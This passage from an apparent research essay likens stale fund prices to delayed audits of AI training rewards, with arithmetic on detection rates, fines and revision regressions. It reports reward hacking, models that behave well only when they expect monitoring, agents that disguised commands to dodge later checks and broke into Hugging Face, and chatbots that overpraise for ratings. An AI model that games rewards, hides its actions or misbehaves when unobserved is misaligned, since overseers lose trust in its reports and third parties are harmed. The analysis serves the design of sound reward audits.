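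A developer can remove impossible tasks or reward the agent for correctly reporting them, which OpenAI has begun to do. If such a report earns 0.8, reporting an impossible task earns more on average than exploiting it when the audit catches more than 20 percent of exploits. The agent might also report solvable tasks as impossible, so the developer has to check some reports and give no reward for false ones. Checking just over a quarter of reports would be enough here, because a false report would then earn on average slightly less than 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which is what honest work earns.

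Wong and colleagues found that training roughly follows this arithmetic. They simulated a monitor that was right 90 percent of the time and made its mistakes at random. With that monitor, cheating was worth 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, and the trained models' performance was consistent with those values. The monitor checked each attempt before training used the reward, so the experiment tested the incentive but not the effect of a delay.

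Real monitors with similar or better initial accuracy did worse, because the policy learned to cheat in ways they missed. The detection rate therefore matters only for the exploits the policy ends up using. If the policy finds an exploit that the audit catches only 20 percent of the time, that exploit earns an average reward of 0.8, which is more than honest work earns.

Hochberg reports that OpenAI avoids this pressure by leaving rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample. The monitors stay more trustworthy as a result, but training can keep reinforcing the flagged behavior until OpenAI fixes the task or its grader.

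If the developer discards the exploits that the audit catches instead of giving them a reward of zero, every exploit left in the training data has a score of 1, so training still favors exploits over honest work, though more slowly. In Wong and colleagues' coding tests, models still learned to cheat when the researchers discarded flagged answers. In a test of medical advice, discarding helped with one kind of monitor, as part of a combination of changes.

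If the audit wrongly gives zero to a tenth of honest runs, their average falls to 0.54 and the break-even rate rises to 46 percent.

### How much withholding slows training

If each training step has to wait a day for an audit, a run of 400 steps takes more than a year. A developer can keep training on older answers while new audits are under way. But if the policy is updated every ten minutes, rewards that arrive a day late are for answers from 144 steps earlier. Even if the rewards are accurate, the policy may no longer behave as it did when it gave those answers.

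The wait is negligible if the audit is automatic. Jiang and colleagues built a monitor that reads a model's internal states while the model writes code, and it adds about 8 milliseconds. A check that fast can detect an edited test file, but it cannot predict whether a customer will regret a purchase next month.

Auditing a small sample of runs takes less work, but if the developer trains only on the audited runs, the policy gets far fewer rewards. In one of Lee and colleagues' simulations, a program that received every reward achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement over random choice after 18,000 rounds, while one that received a tenth of the rewards achieved about two fifths. If the developer instead trains on every run but audits only a tenth of them, an audit that catches half the exploits it examines will catch 5 percent of all exploits, far below the 40 percent needed.

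### Tracing and punishing

Funds had trouble finding out who was trading, but AI developers can log every run and its reward. Reversing the gain is harder in AI training. Regulators could make a market timer repay money, but each reward slightly changes many of a model's parameters, and later rewards build on those changes. The practical remedy is to restore a copy of the model from before the exploit, which also discards anything useful it has learned since.

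Large penalties can compensate for rare detection. With detection at 5 percent, an exploit in the example earns an average reward of 0.95. If each exploit that the audit catches also incurs a fine of *F*, honest work earns more on average when 0.95 − 0.05*F* < 0.6, so the fine must be more than seven times the reward for a successful exploit. The policy would receive this fine only once in 20 exploits on average, so it might need many exploits to learn from it. Hochberg also shows that a fine makes concealment more valuable, because hiding an exploit avoids both the lost reward and the fine.

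Punishment works differently on people than on AI models because people can anticipate it. Fund companies that regulators never punished could still see what happened to others. Training changes a policy only through the rewards that policy receives, so a penalty that arrives after training has ended, or that another model receives, has no direct effect on it.

Current language models complicate this distinction because they can reason about whether someone will check their work. OpenAI warns that a model might behave well mainly because it believes someone is monitoring it. If a customer has strict data-retention rules, such a model might infer that its actions are less likely to be logged and reviewed later, and then misbehave. Expecting a review can also lead a model to hide its actions. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents that expected a later check disguised some of their commands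 in about 7 percent of the transcripts investigators examined. OpenAI said none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors used.

### Does the agent's information predict the revision?

The test that Chalmers and colleagues used on fund prices can also be applied to a reward, though no one appears to have done this with the rewards used to train a language model. Let *S* be the score that training uses, *S*′ a later verdict on the same run, and *z* something the agent knew or did before it received *S*. The regression is

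*S*′ − *S* = *a* + *bz* + *e*,

where *e* is the part of the revision that *z* does not predict. In the example, let *z* be 1 if the agent used the exploit and 0 if it worked honestly. The audit cuts half of the exploit scores from 1 to 0 and leaves honest scores alone, so the average revision is −0.5 for exploits and zero for honest work. This gives *a* = 0 and *b* = −0.5.

A fund trader can profit from a predictable revision in either direction, but a policy gains only from actions whose scores are too high, so the developer should look for actions that predict a downward revision. If every score is too high by the same amount, *a* is negative but *b* is zero, and training methods that compare answers with each other will not favor any of them.

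Large revisions are not necessarily exploitable. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, studied US estimates of gross national product, which the government publishes soon after each quarter and revises for years. If an early estimate is the best possible forecast, revisions reflect only news that nobody had at the time. If the estimate contains measurement error, it helps predict the revision, because unusually high figures tend to be revised down.

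Early estimates of real growth from late 1975 to 1982 were very imprecise. When the estimate 15 days after the quarter showed no growth, there was an 18 percent chance the final figure would be above 2 percent. Yet Mankiw and Shapiro found that none of the early estimate, interest rates or stock returns reliably predicted the total revision. They had fewer than 30 quarters of data, so they could have missed a modest pattern. An AI grader whose scores are later revised a lot may likewise be safe from this kind of exploitation if the agent cannot predict the revisions.

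To run the test on a reward, a developer would need:

1. The score that training used and a later verdict on the same run, on the same scale.
2. A record of what the agent observed and did before it received the score.
3. Later verdicts on a random sample of runs, including ones that looked fine.
4. Some actions chosen at random with known probabilities, as in Lee and colleagues' logs, to separate the effect of an action from the difficulty of the task.
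5. A separate set of runs to check any predictor found in the first set.

Detecting rare exploits requires a large sample. If 1 percent of runs use an exploit, a random sample of 1,000 runs will include about ten that do, and an audit that catches half of them will lead to only about five revisions.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, ran a similar regression on language models' beliefs. They measured how strongly a model believed something before and after reasoning about it, and tested whether the initial belief predicted the change, which it should not do for a rational reasoner. The changes were predictable across many models and subjects, usually toward greater confidence in the initial view. Models with more predictable changes tended to forecast less accurately.

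Their test does not require knowing the right answers, so developers could use it on an AI judge that scores a run early and again after seeing more evidence. However, a judge that never changes its score would pass even if it were always wrong. The reward test has the same weakness. In the example, the audit misses half of the exploits, so the measured revision of −0.5 understates how much the original scores overrated them. If the audit missed all of them, the test would not detect any overrating.

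### No live price, and different victims

Funds used New York prices to update Tokyo prices. AI evaluators sometimes have an equally good source of current information, such as a program they can run again or a proof that software can check. For medical advice or a business plan, they may have no independent source, which puts them closer to the position of a private credit fund valuing its loans.

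Chalmers and colleagues argue that a good price depends on both the information and the incentives of whoever sets it. Mutual funds could have used futures prices but had little incentive to do so. An AI developer often has a strong incentive to score its model accurately, because inaccurate scores lead to a worse product, but it lacks the information to do so. Rules that force evaluators to use information they already have would therefore help less in AI than they did in funds.

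The losses also fall on different people. A fund trader's gain measured the other holders' loss, but a training reward is only a number, so its size does not show how much harm the policy did. A false speedup on a benchmark may waste some of the developer's computing time. A chatbot that earns high ratings by overpraising a television harms the customer, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed a company that had no part in the test.

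A coding model that cheats on its own tests harms its developer, so the developer has reason to fix it. But a developer may profit for some time from a chatbot that customers rate too highly, which gives it less reason to act. In that case, the developer is in a similar position to the fund companies that made deals with timers.

### Is a stale reward just another flawed reward?

Stale rewards may not need separate treatment from other flawed rewards. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. Liang and colleagues use the law to explain the harm from immediate ratings, and Hochberg applies it to reward hacking in general. A policy exploits an error in the same way whether the score is old or was wrong from the start, and developers can use better scorers, penalties and audits in either case.

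Lee and colleagues provide some support for this view. They produced a reward that was misleading but not delayed, so waiting would not have corrected it. They used a public dataset in which a program identifies types of forest from map data. The reward was a classifier's confidence, and they increased the weight on rare forest types, a common adjustment for unbalanced data. At first, the policy that maximized this reward was 50 percent more accurate than always guessing the most common type, but with the heaviest weighting it was 83 percent less accurate.

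Staleness is worth treating separately because it has its own test and its own remedy. If a better verdict will arrive later, a developer can look for predictable revisions without first working out everything the reward leaves out. In the worked example, only the timing changes. Training favors the exploit if it uses the reward before the audit, and honest work if it waits. Hochberg's model does not include this difference because it assumes that the monitor's verdict arrives before the policy receives its reward.

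The separate treatment is worthwhile only where a later score adds information. It would not help with most of the exploits in GPU programming, because waiting a week doesn't correct a false clock reading. A developer can check whether waiting would help, with little effort, by rescoring a random sample of old runs. If the new scores are better informed and lower for particular kinds of behavior, waiting should help. If they match the old scores, either the reward is sound or it has a fault that waiting won't fix.
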